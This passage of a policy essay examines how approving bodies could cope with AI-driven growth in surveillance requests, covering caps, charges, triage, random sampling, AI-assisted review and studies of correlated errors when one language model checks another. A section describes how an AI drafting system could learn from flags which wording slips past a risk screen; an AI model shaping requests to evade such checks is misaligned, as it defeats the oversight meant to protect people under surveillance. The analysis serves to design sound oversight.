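The breakdown leaves out seven errors that IPCO attributes to workflow. It has no category for requests that an official approved but should have refused. If a detective gets the right person's phone records for a poor reason, that does not count as an error here. The figures therefore provide little evidence about the officials' judgement, but they do suggest a limit on what a reviewer can catch from the papers alone. Many of the 405 applications with a wrong identifier probably passed through the office, even though its officials look for such mistakes. If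 a detective has swapped two digits in a phone number throughout the form, nothing on the form will look wrong, and a judge would miss the mistake too.

The record on serious errors is more encouraging. Of the 89 grave cases in Smith's tally, 56 fell in the four years from 2015 to 2018 and only 16 in the seven years since. It is unclear how much of this fall is due to the office, which opened in 2019. In November 2018 the police adopted an Error Reduction Strategy, under which colleagues double-check risky steps such as tracing an internet address to a house, and Smith suggests that this may explain the fall. The number had also already dropped from 21 in 2017 to 9 in 2018, mostly before either change. In 2024 IPCO investigated nine potentially serious cases, in which officers trying to help someone in danger had gone to the wrong address, and decided that none met its definition of serious.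 EconoTimes reported that four errors met that definition in 2025.

So a large office of officials can process hundreds of thousands of requests a year quickly and with few known disasters, which supports the staffing route. But finding out whether the officials approve requests that a judge would refuse would require giving judges the same files.

### The arXiv cap

The clearest recent trial of a cap on AI-assisted submissions comes from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators screen what arrives. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), written on arXiv's behalf, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who went well beyond it. With AI, that limit may no longer hold. Submissions doubled in two years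 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. From 1 October, arXiv allowed each submitter two papers a month as a temporary measure while it improved its moderation.

This resembles the argument about surveillance. The effort of writing had limited the number of papers, and when that effort disappeared, the people who had to check them set a limit by rule. The details of the cap would also suit an approving body. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap, notes that rejected papers count towards it and that nobody may have more than three active submissions at once.

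The preprint server's author cap did not reduce total submissions in its first month. Researchers submitted a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average monthly growth of just under 3% over the previous two years. October's total might have been higher still without the cap, but one month of data isn't enough to tell.

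The total could also keep rising because the cap limits each submitter but not the number of submitters. If 40,000 people had each sent one paper in September, the new rule would have allowed them to send 80,000 in October. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the day after the cap began that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting.

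A cap on state agencies' requests could avoid this mistake by applying to each agency as a whole. Unlike a research group, which can find another co-author, a police force that has used up its requests can't create a second police force. It might still ask a partner agency in a joint investigation to submit on its behalf, so the rules would have to count each request against the agency that wanted the data. arXiv's experience is therefore evidence against one design, but only weak evidence against caps in general.

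Avasthi's main complaint is that the number of papers entering the record now depends on how many hours volunteers have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. This is a good objection for science, because a sound paper normally harms nobody and delaying it only holds up something useful. Surveillance harms the person being watched even when it is justified, and it also harms many people who turn out to be innocent. A legislature can reasonably want the availability of human reviewers to limit surveillance but not scientific publishing.

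### Powers that need no outside consent

The main objection to all three methods is that if requests to an approving body become scarce, expensive or likely to lapse, investigators will turn to powers they can use on their own authority. The public would then have less protection than before, because even a hurried outside reviewer has some chance of stopping a bad request.

The usual example is the American national security letter, which lets the FBI order a phone company, bank or credit agency to hand over records about a customer without first asking a judge. The letters do not cover the content of messages. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (Bellon, Haller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Patriot Act of 2001 widened what the letters could obtain and simplified the internal approval they required. The laws behind the letters initially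 had no clear procedure for judicial review, and strict secrecy rules bound the companies that received them.

Bellon and colleagues found that requests about US persons, roughly citizens and permanent residents, then grew steadily until 2010. This growth is what the objection predicts, but it doesn't prove that agents were avoiding the courts. The FBI was also running more terrorism investigations after 2001, and it might have sent the extra letters even if court orders had been quick and easy to get. Requests about US persons later fell back to their 2003 level, and requests about foreigners overtook them between 2010 and 2015. Use of an unapproved power doesn't always grow, but it can shift towards people with less political protection.

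Displacement also depends on whether the other power obtains the same information. An agent can use a letter that yields billing records instead of a wiretap if the records are enough, but not if the agent needs to hear the call. The risk is therefore greatest for records requests, which are also the most likely to multiply with AI.

British authorities can also act without outside consent. In 2024 they approved 7,157 operations of directed surveillance, which is covert watching that does not involve entering a home or car, without a judicial commissioner's decision. Ministers issued another 436 warrants for intelligence agencies to interfere with property on the same basis. Agencies can also ask for data. At an inspection in 2023, IPCO found that MI5 had arranged for companies to hand over information voluntarily. Some of these companies were partly telecoms operators, and the official code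 of practice restricted inviting such operators to disclose communications data. GCHQ read the code as MI5 did. The commissioner concluded that both agencies had erred by not taking that part of the code into account, though he accepted that strict compliance might be unworkable. The government has since removed the restriction. Nothing in IPCO's account suggests that a shortage of approvals led MI5 to do this, but a shortage would make such arrangements more attractive.

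The reply is that legislators can add these powers to the list of actions that need consent, as they have done before. In 2024 Britain began to require a commissioner's approval before analysts pick out confidential journalistic material from bulk collections. Some time after 2017 it also introduced independent authorisation for when intelligence agencies want communications data solely to investigate serious crime. In one case the commissioner acted without waiting for new legislation. IPCO's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers* recounts that, after errors at the UK National Authority for Counter-Eavesdropping, he told it to stop authorising its own communications data requests. He returned the power once an inspection in December 2022 had satisfied him.

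This is a reasonable reply, but it has a drawback. Every power added to the list sends more work to the body whose time the policy is meant to protect, as IPCO's unfunded new duties did. Attaching a charge to each new power would solve that. Legislators would also have to notice which other powers the agencies had turned to, and the American figures give reason to doubt that they would. Bellon and colleagues found mistakes in the official statistics on national security letters, and the government corrected them only after the researchers reported them, so apparently nobody outside government had been checking closely.

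Even if no agency moved to another power, a strict limit would stop some lawful work. The British office authorised 91% of the applications it decided in 2024. If a cap removed requests at random, about nine in ten of the lost ones would have met the legal test. Forces could reduce that share by dropping their weakest requests first, but they would lose more good ones the further the cap fell below demand. Nearly one in six communications data authorisations in 2024 was for preventing death or injury, and forces can use these powers to find a missing person who may have only a few hours to live. An exemption for emergencies is the obvious answer, but given how forces used the urgent grade, somebody would need to check afterwards whether the emergencies were real.

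A charge would prevent less of this work than a cap, because a force could always pay £19 to look for a missing person. For the same reason, it would do much less to limit the total number of requests. A legislature that mainly fears careless approvals should prefer the charge, while one that fears the amount of surveillance itself will need a cap and will have to accept that some justified requests won't be made.

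## The case for triage and sampling

A legislature could let agencies send as many requests as they like, without caps or charges, and not require a person to read every one. Supporters want reviewers to spend their time where it is most likely to change a decision. Reading a thousand sound requests for phone records changes no decisions, but an extra hour on a doubtful one might stop an unlawful intrusion.

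Supporters usually recommend using triage and sampling together. Triage sorts requests by risk to decide which ones a judge or official will see. Sampling picks requests at random to estimate how many of the unseen ones are faulty. An approving body that relied on triage alone could miss most of the unlawful requests without knowing it, while one that only sampled would know roughly how many it was missing but would stop almost none of them.

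Similar advice is becoming standard for AI agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reporting on a conference of AI developers, officials and academics in Singapore, consider it impossible for people to approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. They recommend placing human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and relaxing the requirements for agents that prove reliable. This advice is for organisations that run agents on their own behalf. A company that lets a bad action through often suffers the consequences itself, whereas an unlawful wiretap harms the person whose calls the police record.

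Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) take a similar view of American civil courts, where many people have no lawyer and judgments are often mistaken. They argue that due process has to cover how courts organise themselves to decide many cases accurately, as well as the opportunities they give each litigant. Someone who took the same view of surveillance would ask how many wrongful requests get through, rather than how many requests a judge has signed.

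### What a sample can find

Suppose AI systems produce a million requests a year, and the approving body checks some of them at random. If a share $p$ of all requests is faulty, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen requests are all sound is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, that figure has to fall to 0.05, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Share of requests that are faulty | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
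|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula does not include the total number of requests, so 2,995 cases are as informative about ten million requests as about one million, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. This is the main attraction of sampling when volume is growing. At half an hour each, 2,995 cases would take one reviewer about a year, whereas reading the whole million would take 313 reviewers about a year.

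A sample is also small enough to check thoroughly. The office would need 15 reviewers to spend a full day on each of 3,000 cases. They could phone the detective, open the case file and compare the number on the form with the number in the evidence. This would catch mistakes, such as swapped digits, that a quick check of every case would miss.

If 30 of the 3,000 were faulty, the best estimate of the fault rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%. For a million requests, that range is 7,000 to 14,000 faulty ones. If the reviewers found no faults, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, but there could still be almost 1,000 unlawful requests among the million.

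The sample gives any one person very little protection. A sample of 3,000 from a million cases has a 0.3% chance of including a particular wrongful action, so if an official has a single political opponent's phone records pulled, the sample will almost certainly miss it. The chance of finding at least one such abuse reaches 50% only if there are about 231 of them. If the five wrongful stops that followed from GCHQ's faulty method had been among the million cases, the sample would have had about a 1.5% chance of including any of them.

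The approving body also has to decide in advance what it will do when it finds a fault. Factories that inspect goods by sampling often reject a whole batch if the sample is bad. An approving body could likewise check 299 requests from each batch and send the entire batch for human review if any were faulty. An agency with a 1% fault rate would get a batch through only one time in twenty. But an agency with a 0.1% fault rate would still fail about a quarter of the time, and reviewers would then have to read many sound requests. The approving body could tolerate one or two faults in each sample, but it would need a larger sample to stay as strict with an agency that has a 1% fault rate.

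### What a screen catches and misses

Now suppose that 1,000 of the million requests are unlawful, and software screens the full million. The software only sorts requests and does not advise the person who reads them. It flags 95% of the unlawful requests and 5% of the lawful ones.

| | Unlawful | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a human | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Seen by no human | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
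| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The screen sends about one request in twenty to human reviewers. Under 2% of those are unlawful, because lawful requests are so common that even the small share flagged far outnumbers the unlawful ones. A flag is therefore weak evidence that a request is unlawful, and the reviewer still has to decide whether it is.

The screen does give reviewers much more time for that work. With a million requests, 100 reviewers have just under ten minutes for each. If they read only the flagged ones, they have more than three hours. Suppose that with three hours for each request, they catch 90% of the unlawful ones they see. They would stop 855 and miss 95. The screen would miss another 50, so 145 unlawful requests would get through. To do better by reading everything, the reviewers would have to catch more than 85.5% of the unlawful requests while spending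 only about ten minutes on each request.

The case for triage depends on how much worse reviewers' decisions get when they hurry, and on how large the caseload is. Britain's communications data office has up to 27 minutes for each request. Screening most requests out of human review would give its staff some more time for the rest, but probably not enough to justify leaving hundreds of thousands unread. The case for triage is much stronger with ten million requests and under a minute for each.

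All of this assumes that the screen catches 95% of the unlawful requests. To check that, somebody has to read some of the unflagged requests, because counting refusals among the flagged ones doesn't show how many the screen missed.

### How lawyers check a pile nobody read

American lawyers have faced this problem for more than a decade. A company in a lawsuit may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones. In one common method, lawyers label some of the documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from their choices. People then read only the remaining documents that the software selects.

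*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) explains how to check the results. Reviewers label a random sample of the documents and compare their labels with what the search found. If the sample contains 100 relevant documents and the search found 80 of them, the search's estimated recall, the share of relevant documents found, is 80%. Lawyers also use elusion, the share of the unread documents that are relevant. In the example of the million requests, the screen's recall for unlawful requests is 95% and elusion is about one in 19,000.

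This check is easy to get wrong. Lawyers often stop reading as soon as the sample indicates that they have reached their target. Lewis and colleagues prove that this rule falls short on average, because the lawyer checks repeatedly and stops at the first lucky result. If the target is to find half of the relevant documents, and the sample contains ten of them, a lawyer who stops after finding the fifth will have found only about 45% of all relevant documents on average. An agency that adjusted its screen and retested it on the same sample until it passed would have a similar problem. The approving body should therefore fix the test in advance and use new cases for each new version of the screen.

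Lewis and colleagues note that courts have penalised parties for missing their stated targets, so a lawyer who promises 80% recall risks a penalty for falling short. A lack of valid tests has also limited the use of some methods. It would make sense to copy both practices for warrants, letting an agency use a screen only after it passes a valid test and imposing a penalty if later samples show that the screen is failing.

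The courts' tolerance for missed documents is harder to copy. Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, notes that the federal rules require a reasonable search rather than a perfect one. He also reports that people do poorly without software. In a study he co-wrote, two teams of human reviewers found 49% and 54% of the relevant documents. In a 1985 study, lawyers searched by keyword until they believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found 20%. Reading everything by hand is evidently a weaker standard of comparison than it sounds, and reviewers' confidence that they have found enough should be checked against a sample.

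But Roitblat's main reason for accepting a partial search is that the same facts tend to appear in many documents, so a lawyer who misses one email will often find its contents in another. In a collection of almost 12 million web pages on 64 topics, every topic had turned up by the time he had gone through 8% of the pages. This reasoning doesn't carry over to people under unlawful surveillance, who gain nothing when a judge refuses a similar request about somebody else. Reviewers who have seen 950 unlawful requests will still understand most of what is going wrong, unless the other 50 escaped because they were unlike anything the screen was trained to catch.

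Unlawful requests may also be too rare for the lawyers' test to be practical. If one email in ten is relevant, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 100 relevant ones, but if one request in a thousand is unlawful, a sample of that size contains about one. To show with 95% confidence that a screen catches at least 80% of unlawful requests, the sample must contain at least 14 of them, and with only 14 the screen must catch every one. Finding 14 would mean reading about 14,000 requests, which is more than four years' work for one person. A screen that caught 95% of unlawful requests would still pass this test only about half the time.

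Sampling only the unread requests takes less work but reveals less. The next table shows the probability that a sample of 3,000 of them contains at least one unlawful request.

| Share of unlawful requests the screen catches | Unlawful requests it misses | Chance that the sample contains one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 15% |
| 80% | 200 | 47% |
| 50% | 500 | 79% |
| None | 1,000 | 96% |

Such a sample would probably reveal a screen that had stopped working, but a clean result would not show whether the screen was excellent or mediocre. The approving body could also plant requests it knows are faulty and count how many the screen flags, though this would test only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.

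### Random reviews of veterans' appeals

For about fifteen years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals ran what amounted to an experiment on random review. The Board hears appeals from veterans, mostly about disability benefits. Its roughly 90 judges decided some 50,000 cases a year, more than 500 each. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied a programme that selected 5 to 10% of the judges' draft decisions at random. Full-time staff attorneys read the selected drafts, and if they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out.

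Because drafts were chosen for review at random, the reviewed drafts were on average like the others before the review. Any later difference in how often veterans appealed, or how often a court overturned the decision, would be the effect of the review. Across nearly 600,000 cases, Ho and colleagues found no appreciable difference.

The reviewers were skilled but counted errors very leniently. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works, the board told Congress and the public for over a decade that 91 to 95% of its decisions were accurate. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, nearly three-quarters were sent back. Veterans with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so that rate can't be applied to all the board's decisions, but the reviewers were still passing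 many that would not survive outside scrutiny.

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the failure was probably by design. The programme had to both correct errors and produce the board's accuracy score, and every error the reviewers recorded lowered the score. David Ames, a co-author of the study, had run the review office. In the companion article *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the board used the programme to reassure Congress.

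If judges had taken more care over every draft because any of them might be reviewed, both groups would have improved, and the experiment would not have detected it. But the number of decisions the court sent back gives little reason to think this happened on a large scale. The board has since continued with a similar system. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the board was still checking random drafts each month for errors it defined itself, and had not fully examined why the common ones occurred.

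These results are a serious warning about sampling, but not a reason to abandon it. Marcus, who co-wrote the veterans study, still thinks courts should manage accuracy across all their cases, and Ames and colleagues want both outside intervention and better internal management. An approving body could avoid the board's main mistake by having someone else define and count its errors.

Sampling is also harder to check when surveillance is secret. Veterans can appeal the board's decisions, and those appeals gave researchers a second opinion on thousands of cases, which they used to show that the board's score was too generous. Someone who never learns that the police obtained their phone records can't appeal. A lenient sampling programme could therefore report 95% accuracy for years with nothing to contradict it. As a substitute for appeals, judges could decide some of the sampled cases again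 without knowing what the first reviewers concluded.

### The dispute over British data complaints

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator that enforces data protection law, has recently begun to triage complaints on a large scale, and its critics say this is unlawful. The complaints come from people who believe an organisation has misused their personal information. The ICO received 42,315 complaints in the year to March 2025 and 76,743 the following year, according to its *Performance overview*. It had forecast 55,000 at most.

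The ICO used to deal with complaints mostly in the order they arrived. It had no triage team and no consistent way of spotting urgent cases, so complaints about serious problems could go unrecognised and wait in the queue (ICO, 2025).

In February 2026 the ICO adopted new criteria for handling complaints, set out in its *Data protection framework*. Staff consider, among other things, how much harm each complaint describes, whether it involves children, how many people the problem affects and whether it relates to the ICO's strategic priorities. They pass some complaints to a case officer, who weighs the facts and can question the organisation. They record others "for information purposes" without contacting the organisation. A complainant who disagrees can ask for a review.

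In June, the campaign groups Good Law Project and Open Rights Group threatened to take the ICO to court. Their lawyers' letter, Mishcon de Reya's *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2026), argues that sorting a complaint is different from investigating it. Investigating means examining facts to work out whether somebody broke the law, and a regulator that files a complaint away because the harm looks modest has not formed a view on whether anybody did. The letter also objects to where the ICO sets its thresholds for harm. One of the ICO's examples of moderate harm is an employer that wrongly records a conviction against a worker and passes it to a prospective employer. The lawyers expect the ICO to investigate such cases very rarely. They add that people who complain promptly may lose out, because they can't yet show lasting harm.

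The ICO replied that its initial sorting counts as investigation and that it has exclusive discretion over its resources, according to Good Law Project's *We're challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026). An earlier Court of Appeal judgment gives the ICO some support, holding that the commissioner must receive and consider every complaint but has broad discretion over whether to investigate further. The campaigners' lawyers rely on the same judgment, because it also describes the commissioner forming a view on how likely it is that somebody broke the law. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly, in *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*, that complaints were at a record high and the office had to concentrate on those with the greatest risk of harm.

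The campaigners also expect more violations once companies know the ICO is unlikely to pursue minor ones, while the ICO expects fewer because it will deal with the worst cases sooner. The ICO gave no estimate of how many complaints it would set aside, which makes either prediction hard to check. Boguslawski and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK privacy regulator adopts risk-based triage for data protection complaints*, reported in July that complaints had become less likely to lead to an investigation, although each one still gets an initial assessment.

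The ICO plans to count the complaints it sets aside by organisation and look more closely when the number passes a threshold. It gave the example of six complaints in two months. An approving body could similarly count unread requests by police unit and examine any unit whose numbers suddenly jumped. The ICO had not settled the details when it published its framework, and it would not necessarily reopen the individual complaints.

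Triage has not solved the ICO's shortage of staff and money. Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026) reported in August that the backlog was still growing. Complaints had risen by 81% in a year, so the backlog might have been worse without triage. But the ICO had already conceded in *The overall approach* that at busy times even some high-harm complaints might have to wait or go through further triage. Once a regulator has accepted that some cases will go unexamined, it can respond to each new shortage by raising the threshold for examining a case.

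The campaigners' objection would be stronger against triage of surveillance requests. A person who complains to the ICO knows what happened and can still sue the organisation, though this is expensive. When the ICO sets a complaint aside, it leaves things as they are. If an approving body let unflagged requests proceed, the police would get the data and the person it concerned would never know. The body could instead refuse every request it didn't read, but then triage would only decide which requests it read first, and most lawful investigations would fail.

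### Who controls the risk score

Whoever designs the screen decides which requests judges see, and changing a single setting can matter more than changing the law. Suppose an agency complains about delays, and somebody raises the risk score at which the software flags a request. The number of flagged requests falls from 50,900 to 10,000, but the screen now catches 70% of unlawful requests instead of 95%, so it misses 300 rather than 50. The unlawful share of flagged requests, meanwhile, rises from under 2% to 7% (700 of 10,000). Reviewers would therefore refuse a larger share of what they read, and anyone who judged the system by its refusal rate would think it had become stricter.

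Letting the approving body own the screen and choose the setting would be a better safeguard if an outside body limited the fault rate among unread requests and checked it with its own samples. Without that limit, an overworked approving body may adjust the setting to suit the number of staff it has, because it gains from flagging fewer requests. Within the limit, it could change the software as it liked.

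Agencies can also influence the score through their wording. With a screen, the police forces that overused the urgent grade would have a reason to make requests look routine instead, for example by describing a sensitive target in bland terms. The officers, or the AI system that drafts for them, would learn a little more from each flag about which wording attracts attention. If the screen's catch rate fell from 95% to 50% as a result, it would miss 500 unlawful requests instead of 50. Bengio and colleagues' advice about relaxing approval for reliable agents carries a similar risk when applied to agencies, because an agency with a good record would get less scrutiny just when it had learned what reviewers look for.

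Random selection is a good defence here because an officer can't avoid it by changing the wording of a request. If reviewers read a random 5% of the unflagged requests, they would have a better than 99% chance of reading at least one from an officer who used the same trick in 100 of them. That would add about 47,000 requests, nearly doubling the reviewers' load. Reading 1% would add only about 9,500, but the chance of reading at least one of the officer's requests would fall to 63%. Reviewers also have to recognise the trick, which is another reason to check sampled cases against the underlying evidence.

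### Rare abuses and people nobody considered

An officer who abuses the system only once can still escape detection, because neither a random sample nor a screen trained on past cases is likely to catch a single request to find out who has been talking to a journalist. Legislators can deal with some of these abuses by listing the kinds of request that must always go to a judge, whatever their risk score. Britain already does this for requests to identify journalists' sources, which are rare enough that the rule adds little work. But the list works only if the purpose of a request is apparent. An officer who submits a source's phone number as part of an ordinary fraud inquiry would get past both the list and the screen.

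The hardest objection to answer concerns the 50 people affected by unlawful requests that the screen missed. Nobody with the power to refuse considered their cases, and whether the law could treat those requests as approved is a separate problem. Supporters of triage can reply that rushing through every request would leave more victims. If reviewers with ten minutes per request caught only half of the unlawful ones, 500 would get through instead of 145. This is a good reason for a legislature to choose triage, but those 50 people still don't get the review that prior approval was supposed to provide. The risk may also be spread unevenly, because a screen that is bad at recognising weak evidence in one kind of case will keep leaving the same kinds of people without a reviewer.

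Giving every request a brief look would only partly meet the objection. Two minutes for each of the 949,100 unflagged requests would take about a fifth of the reviewers' time and still leave two and a half hours for each flagged one, and every request would have a human signature. But the screen has already rated the unflagged requests low-risk, and two minutes is too short to reveal a mistake, so the signature would be a formality for most of the 50.

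## The case for AI-assisted review and the evidence on it

In AI-assisted review, an AI system summarises, checks or criticises each request, and a human then decides whether to approve it. The assistant is supposed to make the reviewer faster and more accurate. A reviewer with two minutes can rarely find a mistake in a request, but may have time to confirm one that software has already found. The main worry is that reviewers will come to agree with whatever the assistant recommends, so that software in effect makes the decision even though a person signs each approval.

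The judges of the US surveillance court and the British commissioners already get advice from lawyers, so the fair comparison for AI advice is with the advice they have now. An official with a queue of phone record requests usually has no adviser, so AI advice should be compared with no advice.

### What an assistant could do

Suppose a British commissioner has to decide whether MI5 may hack into a suspect's laptop, and the agency has supplied a long file. The simplest AI assistant would summarise it. The commissioner would have less to read, but if they relied on the summary they would miss any fact it left out. Summaries may not save much time either. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Software that highlighted the important passages cut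 their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

An assistant could also check the application's claims against the evidence. If the application states that the suspect called a known arms dealer fourteen times in March, the assistant could find the call log and show that it lists only four calls. It could also catch swapped digits in a phone number. These checks would be possible only if the approving body had access to the police's evidence as well as their forms.

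With access to past decisions, the software could show a commissioner that another commissioner narrowed a similar request last year. This might make decisions more consistent, but it would also repeat old mistakes. Commissioners also refuse requests so rarely that the software would have few refusals to learn from.

The most ambitious kind of assistant would generate some of the arguments for refusal that a lawyer for the target would make. But if it did this for every request, commissioners would receive about 7,200 objections a year and, at their present rate of refusal, agree with 13, so they would soon stop reading them. The assistant would be more useful if it raised an objection only when it could cite a specific page that contradicted the application or failed to support it.

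The commissioner has to read a summary before deciding, and so can't form a view without it. Other kinds of AI help can wait until the commissioner has recorded a provisional decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that people are less likely to rely on AI advice uncritically when they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone, so a link to the relevant line of the call log is safer than a persuasive paragraph.

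Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation takes longer, because the commissioner has to do the whole review without help. As a compromise, the AI could show the relevant passages at the start, ask for a provisional decision, and only then reveal its recommendation. The commissioner would have less searching to do but would still have to think about what the passages meant.

### How human and AI errors combine

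Suppose an assistant misses 10% of bad requests and a human working alone misses 20%. Suppose their errors are also independent, meaning that the bad requests the assistant misses are no harder than the others for the human to catch. If the human upholds every warning and checks everything the assistant clears, a bad request gets through only when both miss it, which happens with 2% of bad requests (10% of 20%).

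If the human always accepts the assistant's clearance, the human's own skill no longer matters and 10% get through. If the human accepts it half the time, 5% get through unchecked, and the human misses a fifth of the other 5%, which makes 6% in all. In general, the share of bad requests that get through is

$$M = m\,[a + (1-a)h]$$

where $m$ is the share that the assistant misses, $a$ is how often the human accepts a clearance without checking, and $h$ is the share of the assistant's misses that the human would also miss after checking. Independence sets $h$ at 20%. If the same things mislead both of them, $h$ is higher. The table compares independence with an $h$ of 60%.

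| How often the human accepts a clearance unchecked | Bad requests approved if errors are independent | Bad requests approved if the human misses 60% of what the AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2% | 6% |
| Half the time | 6% | 8% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

Every figure in the table is lower than the 20% the human would miss alone. Even a reviewer who trusts the assistant completely does better than one without it, provided the assistant is more accurate than the reviewer. This is a strong argument for AI assistance, and critics of automation bias sometimes overlook it.

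But the argument assumes that the human upholds every warning, which would be impractical when bad requests are rare. If the assistant flagged as many lawful requests as the screen did in the triage example, over 98% of its warnings would be false alarms. Reviewers would have to dismiss most warnings and would mistakenly dismiss some correct ones. If they always accepted clearances and dismissed one correct warning in nine, 20% of bad requests would get through, the same share as with no assistant. How reviewers respond to warnings therefore matters as much as whether they over-trust clearances.

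### Errors that models share

An AI reviewer is most likely to miss errors in a request when a similar model drafted it. Developers train most large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on much of the same text and with similar methods, so the models can learn the same misconceptions. If a police force's model wrongly describes an innocent pattern of calls as typical of drug dealing in an application, a similar model used by the judge may not flag the error. The judge who reads both documents will then see what looks like independent confirmation.

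In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this overlap by comparing 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

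The overlap was even larger on legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on only 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. A few of the hardest questions were ambiguous or depended on documents the models did not have, so some of the shared mistakes were due to the test. Still, an approving body should not expect the models in a committee to correct one another's errors.

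Forecasts are less useful evidence because some correlation between forecasters' errors is unavoidable. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among people. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly.

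An approving body needs to know how often a checking model passes another model's mistakes, and none of these studies measures quite that. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Verification Mirage*. They had six fairly small models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own and each other's answers without knowing which model had written them. When checking their own work, the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. After adjustment for each model's general leniency, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

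Having the model solve the problem again with the first answer hidden mostly failed, because it repeated the same or a compatible mistake 79% of the time. It helped to turn the answer into a narrow question about something visible in the medical image, such as which side a shadow was on, and use the result to decide whether to accept the answer. An early version of this method caught 24% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the right ones. Warrants are very different from medical images, so these percentages won't carry over. It still seems wiser to ask an assistant whether a phone bill shows a particular number than whether a request is justified.

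The more practical remedy is to draft with one model and check with a very different one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found that checking worked best across model families and worst when a model checked itself. Stronger models were more likely to pass errors made by their own family. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models by how much a compression program could exploit the overlap in their writing. On a scale of shared wrong answers where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar averaged 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models therefore roughly halves the excess of shared errors over chance but does not remove it.

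In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses difficult mathematics, three models judged steps in a solution more accurately than they wrote them, even when the solutions were their own. Checking may therefore be easier than writing, at least where each step is clearly right or wrong. But *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that stronger models' errors are harder for a checking model to catch, because the reasoning around them is consistent and well organised. As drafting models improve, an approving body should receive fewer bad requests, but those it does receive will probably look more convincing.

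An approving body could therefore require agencies to disclose which models they use, and choose its own from a different developer. This would not help when the mistake is in the evidence. If GCHQ's faulty method for finding people of interest had supplied results to an AI drafting system, a checking model from any company would have read the same misleading results, and somebody would have had to test the method to find the fault.

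### An experiment with debt cases in Los Angeles

The best direct evidence on AI-assisted review comes from debt collection lawsuits. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, which lets it collect without a trial. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in 6% of debt collection cases. Whoever reviews the request therefore hears from one side, as a judge does with a wiretap application, and has to notice what the other side would have pointed out.

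The court's staff review up to 30,000 of these requests a year. Staff spend about four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen legal requirements, according to Worledge and colleagues. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to collect. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none for failing the audited requirements, although the researchers found serious defects in six.

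More staff could have prevented many of these mistakes. The researchers' own assistants took 14.1 minutes per case on average. At that pace, reviewing 30,000 cases a year would take about 7,050 hours instead of 2,000, which would require about three more full-time lawyers.

The researchers instead worked with the court's judges and research attorneys to design an assistant. It converts the scanned filings to text, finds the pages relevant to a requirement and uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to pick out quotations. Software then confirms that each quotation appears in the filings. The model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" only after this check, with a short explanation and links to the highlighted passages. This order makes it harder for the model to invent evidence for a conclusion it has already reached.

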